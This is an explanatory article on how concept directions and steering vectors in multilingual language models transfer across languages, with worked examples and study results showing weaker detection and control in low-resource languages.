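# Concept directions across languages in multilingual language models, and why control is weaker in low-resource languages

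## What a concept direction is and how it is used across languages

A concept direction is a direction in a language model's activation space along which texts that express a concept differ from texts that do not. Researchers have reported such directions for sentiment, truthfulness, the harmfulness of a request and a chatbot's persona. They use a direction to measure how strongly the concept is present while the model processes a text. They also use it for steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model generates text to change the output without retraining.

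Most published directions come from English text, but the models work in many languages. Anyone who builds a safety monitor or a steering method on an English direction therefore needs to know whether it still measures and controls the same concept in Spanish, Swahili or Javanese. The evidence so far is uneven. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted a direction for the same persona in each of 31 languages and found that it tends to match the English one less well in languages with less text on the web.

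### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. It often keeps a common English word as one token but splits rarer words into several. For example, the Qwen-3 tokeniser splits "abhorrence" into "ab", "hor" and "rence" (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026, *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*). The average number of tokens per word, called fertility, differs between languages.

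The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list using the hidden states of earlier tokens, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next. Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each hidden state. Each of its hidden states is therefore a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so any two have a distance and an angle between them.

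The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the idea as a sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the hidden state and each c is the vector of one concept in the text. In this view, the hidden state after "I loved the film" includes vectors for films, positive sentiment, and the English language.

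Researchers still dispute how much of this is true. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some features are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify the model, layer, feature and set of texts for which it holds. Changing the language changes the set of texts, so showing that a claim holds in English does not test it in Swahili.

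### Finding, scoring, steering and comparing

The usual way to find a concept direction is the difference of means. One collects positive examples, which express the concept, and negative examples, which do not, runs both through the model, and subtracts the average hidden states at a chosen layer:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

If the two groups match in everything except the concept, the other vectors in the sum cancel and the concept's vector remains. Researchers take the hidden state from different tokens. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, use the last token of each text. Laurent and colleagues average over the tokens of a word or phrase, and Yoo and colleagues average over all the tokens of the model's answer.

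The score of a new hidden state is its projection onto the direction, where ‖v‖ is the norm, or length, of v:

score(h) = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The dot product h · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to give a score. A high score means that the hidden state lies far towards the positive side. To test a direction, researchers compute the AUC, which is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive example scores higher. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

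Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state and lets the remaining layers continue from there:

h′ = h + αv

The experimenter chooses the strength α, and a negative α pushes in the opposite direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that steering is also a causal test. A direction can separate two sets of texts merely because it correlates with the difference between them, but if adding it consistently changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence that the model's computation depends on it.

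For two directions v and w, say from English and from Swahili, cosine similarity measures agreement in angle and ignores length:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

It is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

### An example in two dimensions

In this invented example, each hidden state has two numbers instead of thousands. The positive sentences "I loved the film" and "What a wonderful evening" have the hidden states (5, 4) and (7, 6). The negative sentences "I hated the film" and "What a dreadful evening" have (1, 2) and (3, 2).

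The positive sentences average (6, 5) and the negative ones (2, 2), so the sentiment direction is v = (4, 3), with norm 5. The positive sentences score 6.4 and 9.2, and the negative ones 2.0 and 3.6. A sensible threshold is 5.3, halfway between the two groups' average scores.

Suppose a new sentence, "The waiter forgot our order", has the hidden state (2, 3). Its score is (2×4 + 3×3)/5 = 3.4, which is on the negative side of the 5.3 threshold. Steering with strength 1 moves it to (6, 6), with a score of 8.4. Strength 0.5 moves it to (4, 4.5), with a score of 5.9, just over the threshold. If the later layers produce approving text whenever the score exceeds the threshold, either strength is enough to make them do so for this complaint.

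The direction v comes from English, the source language, and problems arise when someone uses it in a target language. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift between languages. This change in angle is only one possible fault. The table lists hidden states for translations of the same four sentences into five imaginary languages, each with one fault.

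| Language | Positive examples | Negative examples | Cosine with English direction | AUC of English direction | Correct at English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 4), (7, 6) | (1, 2), (3, 2) | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Wrong angle | (1, 7), (3, 7) | (1, 2), (3, 2) | 0.6 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Weak separation | (5.6, 4.7), (3.2, 2.9) | (4.8, 4.1), (2.4, 2.3) | 1 | 0.75 | 2 of 4 |
| Shifted scores | (1, 1), (3, 3) | (−3, −1), (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
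| Mismatched size | (1, 0.8), (1.4, 1.2) | (0.2, 0.4), (0.6, 0.4) | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| No effect on output | as English | as English | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |

#### Wrong angle

In this language the sentiment direction points straight up, along (0, 5). The English direction still ranks all the examples correctly, but the gap between the average scores shrinks from 5 to 3, which is 5 times the cosine of 0.6. Steering is affected more, because adding (4, 3) to a negative sentence moves it 3 units towards the positive examples and 4 units sideways, in a direction unrelated to sentiment. In real models the angle varies a good deal. For the persona direction, Yoo and colleagues report cosines with English from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

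#### Weak separation

Here the angle is perfect, but one negative sentence scores higher than one positive sentence, so no threshold sorts all four correctly. A direction computed from this language's own examples would also depend heavily on which examples were used. Without (5.6, 4.7) on the positive side and (2.4, 2.3) on the negative side, the difference of means is (−1.6, −1.2), which points the opposite way. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found much poorer separation between harmful and harmless requests in Bashkir and Tajik than in English.

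#### Shifted scores

Every hidden state has moved by (−4, −3), which lowers every score by 5. The ranking is still perfect and the English direction still points from the negative group to the positive one, but all four sentences now score below the English threshold. A monitor using that threshold would classify every text in this language as negative. Setting the threshold to 0.3 for this language corrects the problem.

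If a hidden state is a sum of concept vectors, such a shift could arise because each language adds its own constant vector to every hidden state. That vector cancels in the difference of means but remains in the score. Yoo and colleagues observed such a shift in Qwen3-32B, where the model's default state fell below a threshold calibrated on English in all 30 of the other languages.

#### Mismatched size

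This language's hidden states are the English ones divided by five. Its own sentiment direction is (0.8, 0.6), with norm 1. Adding the English (4, 3) to the average negative state, (0.4, 0.4), gives a score of 5.56, three times as high as any of the four sentences reaches. The later layers then receive an input unlike anything that ordinary text produces, and the output may fall apart. A strength of 0.2 would have been right. With hidden states five times larger than English ones the problem reverses, and the same push barely moves anything. (Shrinking the hidden states also lowers the natural threshold, to 1.06, so a mismatch in size brings a shift in scores with it.)

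Laurent and colleagues describe a case of this kind in Gemma-3. Their steering signal had a norm of about 5,000, while Javanese hidden states had a norm of about 2,000. When they steered at full strength, the model's text in lower-resource languages became incoherent, which they attribute to the difference in norms.

Weak separation and mismatched size are easy to confuse because the native direction has norm 1 in both imaginary languages. The spread of scores within each group distinguishes them. The discriminability index d′, which *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) applies to steering vectors, is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by that spread. It is about 4.4 in English and in the language with small hidden states, but only about 0.7 in the language where the groups overlap. A short direction is therefore ambiguous unless the size of the surrounding hidden states is known.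 Yoo and colleagues found shorter persona directions in lower-resource languages, and the trend remained when they measured length relative to each language's average hidden-state norm.

#### No effect on output

In the last language, every hidden state, score and threshold is the same as in English, so the English direction can still be used to measure the concept. But suppose the later layers respond only to movement along (−3, 4) when they produce text in this language. That direction is perpendicular to the English direction, (4, 3), so adding any multiple of the English direction does not change the output.

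In English too, a concept can be easy to detect in a model's hidden states but hard to control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real and invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A simple linear classifier on the hidden states separated the two with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. Yet when the researchers added the difference-of-means direction, the model refused less often and fabricated more. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which concerns medical errors, cites similar gaps between detection and control in several other domains.

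Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an account of why. They measure a concept's expression by the total probability of the tokens that voice it, and show that for a small push the change in this probability is approximately a product:

change ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the output changes overall when the hidden state moves along the direction. It is zero in the last imaginary language. Alignment is the correlation between the tokens that the push favours and the tokens that express the concept. When alignment is negative, steering suppresses the concept. Responsiveness is √(P(1−P)), where P is the probability that the concept's tokens already have. It is 0.5 when P = 0.5 but about 0.01 when P = 0.0001, so the same push has about a fiftieth of the effect.

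Shafran and Geva found, across four models and 50 concepts, that while the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. They varied concepts and contexts but not languages. But if a model already gives little probability to the fitting words in a low-resource language, the formula predicts that even a well-aligned direction will have little effect in that language.

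### Three claims that need separate evidence

"The model has a concept of harm in Swahili" can mean at least three things.

A concept can be decoded in a language if some direction, usually one from that language's own examples, ranks new positive examples above negative ones. This is often possible even where data is scarce. Xu and colleagues tested seven value-related concepts, and even their smallest model picked out the positive text in at least 65% of pairs (50% is chance) in every language of its training data. The lowest figure was for Chichewa, which made up 0.00007% of that data.

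Another claim is that the language's direction resembles the English one. Cosine similarity measures this resemblance. Two random directions in a plane often point roughly the same way, but in 2,304 dimensions unrelated directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in magnitude, so 0.4 is a real but partial match. Because extraction is noisy, even the same direction extracted twice doesn't reach 1. When Yoo and colleagues extracted the persona direction twice in the same language, the two versions had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili.

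For control, the most important claim is that the English direction steers the model in the target language. This can be tested only on generated text, and steering must not damage that text. Laurent and colleagues count a success only if the output has the intended sentiment and is still in the language of the prompt. Test sets for this are recent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes one, CLaS-Bench, that covers 32 languages.

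None of these claims guarantees the others. In Llama-3.2, Laurent and colleagues found sentiment directions that agreed closely across languages, yet steering succeeded less than 8% of the time in Javanese and Sundanese. Ivanova found the opposite pattern for refusal. At the layer she used, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, but adding the English direction still cut compliance with harmful requests in Bashkir from 88% to 41%. The cosine between two languages' directions therefore does not establish whether steering will work.

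Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between whether a model forms a representation, which decoding tests, and whether it uses that representation to produce its output, which only an intervention can test.

### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. Developers rarely publish the language mix of their training data, so researchers often use a proxy, such as a language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Yoo and colleagues call a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. By the November 2024 figures, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian are high-resource; Korean, Thai and Hindi are medium-resource; and Tamil, Burmese, Javanese and Swahili are low-resource.

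The tiers vary between studies, and even within one. Yoo and colleagues class Indonesian as high-resource, while Laurent and colleagues class it as mid-resource. Yoo and colleagues also put Bengali under medium-resource in one list and low-resource in another. A language's share of web text can also differ from its share of a particular model's training data. Yoo and colleagues think Chinese probably makes up more of the training text of Qwen3, which a Chinese company develops, than of Common Crawl.

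Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) propose another scheme in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, sorting languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled digital data is available for them. Languages in class 0, "The Left-Behinds", have almost no such data. Those in class 2 have a small set of labelled datasets, those in class 3 have gained from training on unlabelled text, and class 5 holds the few languages, including English, that benefit from every advance.

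Neither scheme counts speakers, and a language with many speakers can rank below one with far fewer. In Ivanova's comparison, Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and is in class 2, while Polish, with 40 million, is in class 4. Belarusian reaches class 3 with 5.1 million speakers, but Tajik, with 8.4 million, and Bashkir, with 1.1 million, are both in class 1. A language moves into a higher class when it has digital text and people who build tools for it, and these depend on schooling, the language of the state and money as well as on the number of speakers. Ivanova, citing earlier work, treats socio-political factors and the agency of the language community as separate dimensions of resource status.

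*Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) groups languages by speakers, using Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's living languages. The grouping combines three sizes of user population with four grades of vitality, from institutional to extinct. It suits questions about how many people a weakness affects. Studies of steering mostly use data-based measures, which are closer to what a model could have learned from. A finding that control weakens "in low-resource languages" is therefore about languages with little text, which range from Bashkir, with about a million speakers, to Yoruba, which has more speakers than Polish.

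## Which parts of a model languages share

An English direction can work in Swahili only if the model represents the concept similarly in both languages at the layer in question. This similarity varies by layer, and researchers usually describe three stages. Early layers turn the tokens of the input language into a representation of meaning. Middle layers operate on that representation, much of which is shared across the languages the model handles well. Late layers turn the result into words in the output language.

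A French prompt might ask a model for the opposite of "petit" (small). In the early layers, the hidden states depend heavily on the French tokens, and the model joins the pieces of split words into units. In the middle layers, the hidden states represent smallness, the request for an opposite and then largeness, in much the same form as for an English or Chinese prompt. They also encode that the text is in French. The late layers combine largeness with French, and "grand" becomes the most probable next word.

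### Reading the middle layers as words

To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix that contains one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so one can apply this step early to see which words an intermediate hidden state is closest to, a technique called the logit lens. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama-2, a family of Meta models whose training data was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One task was to translate words such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could directly compare the probabilities of the Chinese and English words.

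The largest version, which has 80 layers, showed three phases. In layers 1–40, the lens gave almost equal probability to all 32,000 tokens. In layers 41–70, a few tokens dominated, and the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became the more probable of the two only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues think the model's middle layers represent concepts, rather than translating the input into English first. In their interpretation, these concepts aren't words in any language, but each lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because most of the training text was English. They measured how much of a hidden state lies in directions that affect the token probabilities, relative to a typical token vector. The figure was only about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so the lens doesn't capture most of a middle-layer hidden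 state.

The detour through English also depended on the model's vocabulary. When the model only had to repeat a word, the detour was weaker for Chinese, where every test word was a single token, than for Russian, where only 13% were.

Another weakness of the logit lens is that it treats all layers as if they used the same coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and uses that estimate to convert the hidden state to the final layer's coordinates before reading it. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings were mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, corresponded to abstract concepts in the middle, and switched to the predicted next token in the last few layers. This pattern fits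 the three stages, though it concerns the change from abstract content to words, not the difference between languages.

### Changing the concept and the language separately

Neither lens shows whether later layers use what it reveals. Testing that requires changing the hidden states, which Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) did with activation patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They ran a model on two prompts, copied a hidden state from the first (the donor) into the same layer of the second (the recipient), and let the model finish. If the answer changes, the copied state contained the information that changed it.

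Dumas and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state, one layer at a time, from a donor prompt to a recipient prompt in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The donor prompt asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the recipient prompt asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Copying at layers 0–11 changed nothing, and the model answered with the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12–16 it answered "limone", the Italian word for "lemon", and from about layer 17 it answered "libro", the Italian word for "book". The last token's hidden state thus contains the output language several layers before it contains the concept, and at the layers in between an experimenter can change the language without changing the concept. This order is specific to the task, as Dumas and colleagues cite parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite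 order.

Copying hidden states at the word to be translated, instead of at the end of the prompt, changed the concept but not the language. The model then answered with the Chinese word for "book".

Two explanations remained. The model might store the concept separately from the language, or it might store "book in German" as a unit and have a separate mechanism for each pair of languages. To decide between them, the researchers took the hidden states for "book" from prompts in five input languages and inserted their average. If concept and language simply add up, the average is

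z̄ = z(book) + ⅕ [z(German) + z(Dutch) + z(Chinese) + z(Spanish) + z(Russian)]

and the concept survives intact. If they are entangled, the average is a blend of five different objects that no translation mechanism expects. In the experiment, the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not have this effect, so the gain came from mixing languages. The same improvement appeared in several other models, including Aya 23, which its developers trained to be multilingual.

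The difference of means relies on the same kind of sum. If the sum held exactly for every concept, directions from any two languages would agree apart from noise, but the persona directions do not. Dumas and colleagues tested only very simple concepts and left out those specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

Circuit tracing also follows the intermediate steps of a computation. A separately trained network breaks the model's activity into components called features, which usually have a recognisable meaning, and circuit tracing maps which features activate which others. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese activate shared features for smallness, opposites and largeness. Of 27 features in the shared part of the circuit, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only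 10 were among the most influential features on all three. Other features track the prompt's language and select the word in that language.

Each part can be changed on its own. Replacing the features for opposites with synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the features for smallness with English features for heat produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym features took effect only at about four times their natural strength, and this threshold was similar in all three languages. Features taken from English can therefore steer French and Chinese at roughly the strength that works in English. But French and Chinese both have plenty of text, and the result may not extend to Bashkir.

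A broader comparison used paragraphs on many topics and their translations. It measured overlap in each layer as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one. Overlap was high in the middle layers and low in the first and last layers, as the three-stage account predicts. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for language pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

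### Features that respond to one language

The middle layers also contain features that are active in one language and almost silent in others. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for them in three models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

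h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each direction d is a feature, b is a constant, and most of the weights f are zero for any given token. The researchers scored every feature by its average weight on text in one language minus its average on text in nine others. For most languages, one feature stood out. In layer 10 of Gemma 2-2B, for example, one feature had a high average weight on Chinese text and low averages on text in the other languages.

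Language-specific features respond to the language of the context as well as to the token itself. Deng and colleagues tested this with sentences that switch language before the last noun. When a Korean noun followed Spanish text, the Spanish feature was more active on the noun than when the noun stood alone, and the Korean feature was less active.

The researchers then removed each hidden state's component along a language's two highest-scoring features. The model's predictions became much worse in that language and changed little in the others. In six layers of Gemma 2-2B, however, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two features for Spanish, a related language, and removing it affected Spanish too.

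The ten languages in this study are mostly well resourced. Failing to find such a feature for a rarer language would be weak evidence that the model has none. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English represent other languages poorly, because common English patterns fill the dictionary. It compared English-only and multilingual autoencoders of the same design, both trained on 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Steering the output language of Gemma 2-9B with the multilingual autoencoders gave better language accuracy and text quality. The gains were smaller in Llama-3.1-8B.

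### Is the shared space neutral or centred on English?

Researchers agree that languages share much of the middle layers but dispute whether the shared representation is neutral between languages or centred on English. Dumas and colleagues present their averaging experiment as evidence for neutral concepts. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make their main decisions about meaning in a space closest to English, whatever the input and output languages. Wendler and colleagues take a position between these two, describing a concept space that leans towards English.

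Schut and colleagues applied the logit lens to whole sentences. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, its intermediate layers produced "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns appeared, but small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. They then checked how often a word's English equivalent appeared in earlier layers across 720 generated sentences per model. For Mandarin, the share was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, whose training covered 23 languages. Mandarin is the clearest case because it shares no spellings with English, whereas a word like "water" could be either Dutch or English.

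But these figures depend on the same lens, which would also show a language-neutral concept as English if the concept lay near its English word. The steering results are more direct evidence. Schut and colleagues made directions for 72 topic words, such as "animal", from sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They counted steering as successful if the output contained the word in the intended language and did not collapse into stuttering. Directions made from English sentences generally worked better than those made from sentences in the output language.

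An advantage for English directions could mean that the model's space is centred on English, since the source language should make no difference in a perfectly neutral space. The advantage could also come from noise. A model that processes English best may also produce the least noisy average for English, so the English direction could be a better estimate of a language-neutral direction. Yoo and colleagues' repeated extractions agreed more closely in English than in Swahili, which makes this plausible. More examples would help distinguish the two explanations. An advantage due to noise should shrink as the other languages' averages improve, while an advantage due to an English-centred space should remain.

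The circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest a third possibility, in which English has its advantage mainly when the model produces its output. The features for largeness respond in every language tested, but they often have a stronger direct effect on the English word "large" than on its equivalents in other languages. To produce those equivalents, the model depends more on additional features that select a word in the right language.

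These readings make different predictions about English directions:

- If the space is neutral, a direction from any well-covered language should do about as well as an English one, and an average over several languages should do better still, as it did for single words in Dumas and colleagues' experiment. Weak control in Swahili would then come from the early layers, which fail to bring Swahili text fully into the shared space, or from the late layers, which fail to turn the steered concept into Swahili words.
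- If the space is centred on English, English directions should work best everywhere, and adding other languages to the average should dilute them. A Swahili direction would be a weaker copy of the English one, and concepts that Swahili divides up differently would fit badly.
- If each language has a separate space, which is the third option that Schut and colleagues consider, directions from the target language should work best and English ones should do little.

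The evidence counts against separate spaces, at least for well-resourced languages, but it does not yet show which of the other two possibilities is right. Under either one, it makes sense for now to take English directions from the middle layers, because a direction from the late layers would contain more that is specific to English words.

### Steering the output language

Language itself can also be the target of steering, and this tests the late stage directly. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for it, with 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages. For every target language, the model receives all the questions in all 32 languages, 2,240 in total, and has to answer in the target language. A language identifier determines the share of answers in the right language, F. Another model grades each answer's relevance to the question as 0, 1 or 2, and R is the average grade divided by 2. The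 overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 2FR / (F + R)

This formula gives a low score when either measure is low. If every answer is in the right language but the average relevance is 0.1, the score is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55.

The benchmark compares two ways of asking for a language in the prompt with six ways of changing the model's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the simplest of the six did best, with an average score of 84.5 out of 100. It steers with the difference between the model's mean activations on text in the target language and on text in the source language, scaled to length 1. Adjusting individual neurons that respond to particular languages scored 80.1. Directions from trained linear classifiers scored 48.6, and difference of means computed on sparse-autoencoder features scored 42.3. Linear discriminant analysis scored 23.6, and principal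 component analysis scored 15.1. Instructions in the prompt averaged about 67.5, partly because the model often continued in the language of the question when asked to answer in English.

According to *CLaS-Bench*, language-specific structure is concentrated in layers 16–32, the second half of the model. The directions for different languages are least alike in layers 22–32, and most neurons that respond to a single language are in layers 24–28. Related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, have similar directions. These findings agree with the three-stage account about the late layers but not the early ones. *CLaS-Bench* describes the early layers as neutral between languages, whereas feature overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku was low there. The measurements may account for the difference, because averaging over ten million tokens per language removes much of the variation between individual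 tokens, where languages would differ most in the early layers.

The best layer for intervention depends on more than how much languages differ there. In the benchmark, a push of strength 1 was enough in early layers, where strong pushes ruined the text, while layers around 20 needed a strength of 5. *Multilingual Steering by Design* proposes choosing the layer in advance by computing a direction for each language and measuring how much of the variation among these directions a single common component explains. The rule selects layers where that share is about half, so that the languages still have common structure but are already distinct. The study reports that these layers gave the best balance between producing the right language and producing good text.

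Steering can get a model to use the right language but lower the quality of its output. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) used single autoencoder features to steer translations in three models and five well-resourced languages. The output was in the intended language 92% of the time on average. But its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, was much lower than with a plain instruction. For French in Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 22.6 with steering and 44.0 with the instruction. The steered model usually translated the sentence correctly and then continued with meaningless text. In a question-answering task, steering and prompting worked best together. The share of answers in Chinese was 20% with prompting alone, 82% with steering alone and 96% with both.

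The averages in CLaS-Bench also hide a sharp divide between languages:

| Target language | Difference of means | Language-specific neurons | Instruction in English | Instruction in target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.6 | 96.2 | 60.4 | 76.6 |
| Spanish | 94.7 | 94.0 | 74.7 | 65.3 |
| Hindi | 90.5 | 93.2 | 52.5 | 68.0 |
| Swahili | 49.8 | 52.7 | 83.8 | 79.6 |
| Kazakh | 42.1 | 28.7 | 63.7 | 56.6 |
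| Georgian | 32.9 | 27.4 | 80.3 | 67.9 |
| Maltese | 15.6 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 64.5 |
| Tibetan | 8.5 | 7.6 | 33.5 | 38.2 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.5 | 80.1 | 67.7 | 67.3 |

Tibetan scores are low with every method, so the model may write too little usable Tibetan for any method to succeed, or the automatic graders may handle the language badly. But an instruction in the prompt produces relevant answers in Swahili, Georgian and Maltese most of the time, so the model can write these languages and the graders can recognise them. Adding the language's direction instead is much less effective.

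The researchers derived the Swahili direction from Swahili text and used ten million tokens for each language, so neither an English source nor a shortage of examples explains the result. One possible cause is the scaling to length 1, since a strength that suits most languages may be wrong for Swahili. Another possible cause is that adding a single direction does not trigger everything that an instruction does when the model switches to a language it has rarely seen.

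## How closely concept directions match between languages

If languages share much of a model's middle layers, the directions for one concept in different languages should be similar there. Researchers have compared directions for moral values, truth, sentiment, negation and grammar. They usually find that the directions match closely between high-resource languages and less closely for low-resource ones. Part of that gap may come from the measurements, because the methods for finding a direction also work less well in low-resource languages.

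### Seven values in 16 languages

Xu and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2024. They studied seven concepts: commonsense morality, deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (how pleasant an outcome is), fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They took pairs of positive and negative texts from existing English datasets. In one deontology pair, a bus driver's duty is either to drive safely or to leave passengers behind when running late. The researchers used Google Translate to translate every pair into 15 other languages, including Tamil, Swahili and Chichewa, a Bantu language of southern Africa.

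The study uses three families of models trained on different mixes of languages. LLaMA2-chat's training text is mostly English, and no other language in the study exceeds 0.16% of it. BLOOMZ, from the BigScience research project, has a more balanced mix, including 30% English, 16% Chinese, 13% French and 11% Spanish. The developer of Qwen-chat mentions only English and Chinese and does not publish their shares.

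For every concept, language and layer, the researchers computed a direction as the difference of means from 80% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They measured recognition within a language as the share of test pairs in which the positive text scores higher. They measured similarity as the cosine between two languages' directions for the same concept. They also tested each direction on other languages. Transfer from French to Swahili, for example, counts as successful if the French direction is at least as accurate on the Swahili test pairs as the Swahili direction is.

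#### Recognition

The 65% for Chichewa in the smallest BLOOMZ model is an average over the seven concepts. The model recognised toxicity in 72.4% of Chichewa pairs but utilitarianism in only 55.4%. BLOOMZ-7B1, the largest BLOOMZ model in the study, averaged more than 81% in ten of its 12 training languages.

Some concepts were recognisable even in languages that Xu and colleagues count as absent from the training data. In Chichewa, LLaMA2-chat-70B recognised harmfulness in 98.1% of pairs, but utilitarianism in only 54.3%. Xu and colleagues suggest that such models draw on what they learned from other languages. But the harmfulness pairs may also be easy because their texts differ in more than harm. In one pair, the harmless text is a question about customer segments and the harmful text is a command to write a script that attacks software. These texts also differ in topic and grammatical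 form, so a direction could separate them without representing harm.

#### Similarity

Directions from different languages were most alike in the middle layers and less alike near the input and output, as the three-stage account predicts. Larger models recognised the concepts better, but their directions were no more alike across languages.

Which languages had similar concept directions depended on the mix of languages in the training data. In BLOOMZ-7B1, the directions for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, the four languages scarcest in its training data, were the least similar to those for other languages. The directions for Tamil and Telugu, both Dravidian languages, still closely resembled each other, as did those for Swahili and Chichewa, both Bantu languages. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, the directions for English differed most from the rest, while those for the other languages, each a tiny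 share of the training data, were more alike.

Having little training text therefore does not by itself make a language's concept directions differ from those of other languages. In both models, agreement was weakest between languages with very different shares of the training text. Spanish was an exception in BLOOMZ-7B1. Its directions differed from those of other languages despite its large share, and Xu and colleagues do not explain why.

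The training mix also obscured the effect of relatedness between languages. Xu and colleagues took measures of linguistic similarity from a database, lang2vec, and correlated them with the cosines. Across all pairs of languages, they found almost no relationship. They then split the pairs into those that include a high-resource language and those that do not, computed a correlation within each group, and averaged the two. The relationship became clear:

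| Model | Genetic relatedness, all pairs | Genetic relatedness, grouped | Similar syntax, all pairs | Similar syntax, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat-7B | −0.04 | 0.77 | −0.12 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| BLOOMZ-7B1 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

English is related to French, Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan, but in LLaMA2-chat its concept directions differ from theirs. Grouping the English pairs with the rest therefore hides the tendency of related languages to have similar directions. Geographic closeness had a weaker relationship with the cosine similarities, and similarity of sounds had none.

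The grouped figures are rough. The analysis covers 12 languages per model, which gives 66 pairs. In BLOOMZ, only six of those pairs consist of two low-resource languages, including Tamil–Telugu and Swahili–Chichewa. The average gives these six pairs as much weight as the other 60.

#### Transfer

In LLaMA2-chat, which is English-dominated, directions transferred mainly from English to other languages. Xu and colleagues counted successful transfers among eight languages that occur in the training data of both LLaMA2-chat and BLOOMZ. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, none of the other seven languages' directions matched the English one on English text, but six of the seven non-Indonesian directions matched the Indonesian one on Indonesian text. In BLOOMZ-7B1, all seven non-English directions matched the English one on English text. On average, 30% of transfers succeeded in LLaMA2-chat-7B and 71% in BLOOMZ-7B1.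 For the languages with the least training data, transfer remained mostly one-way even in BLOOMZ.

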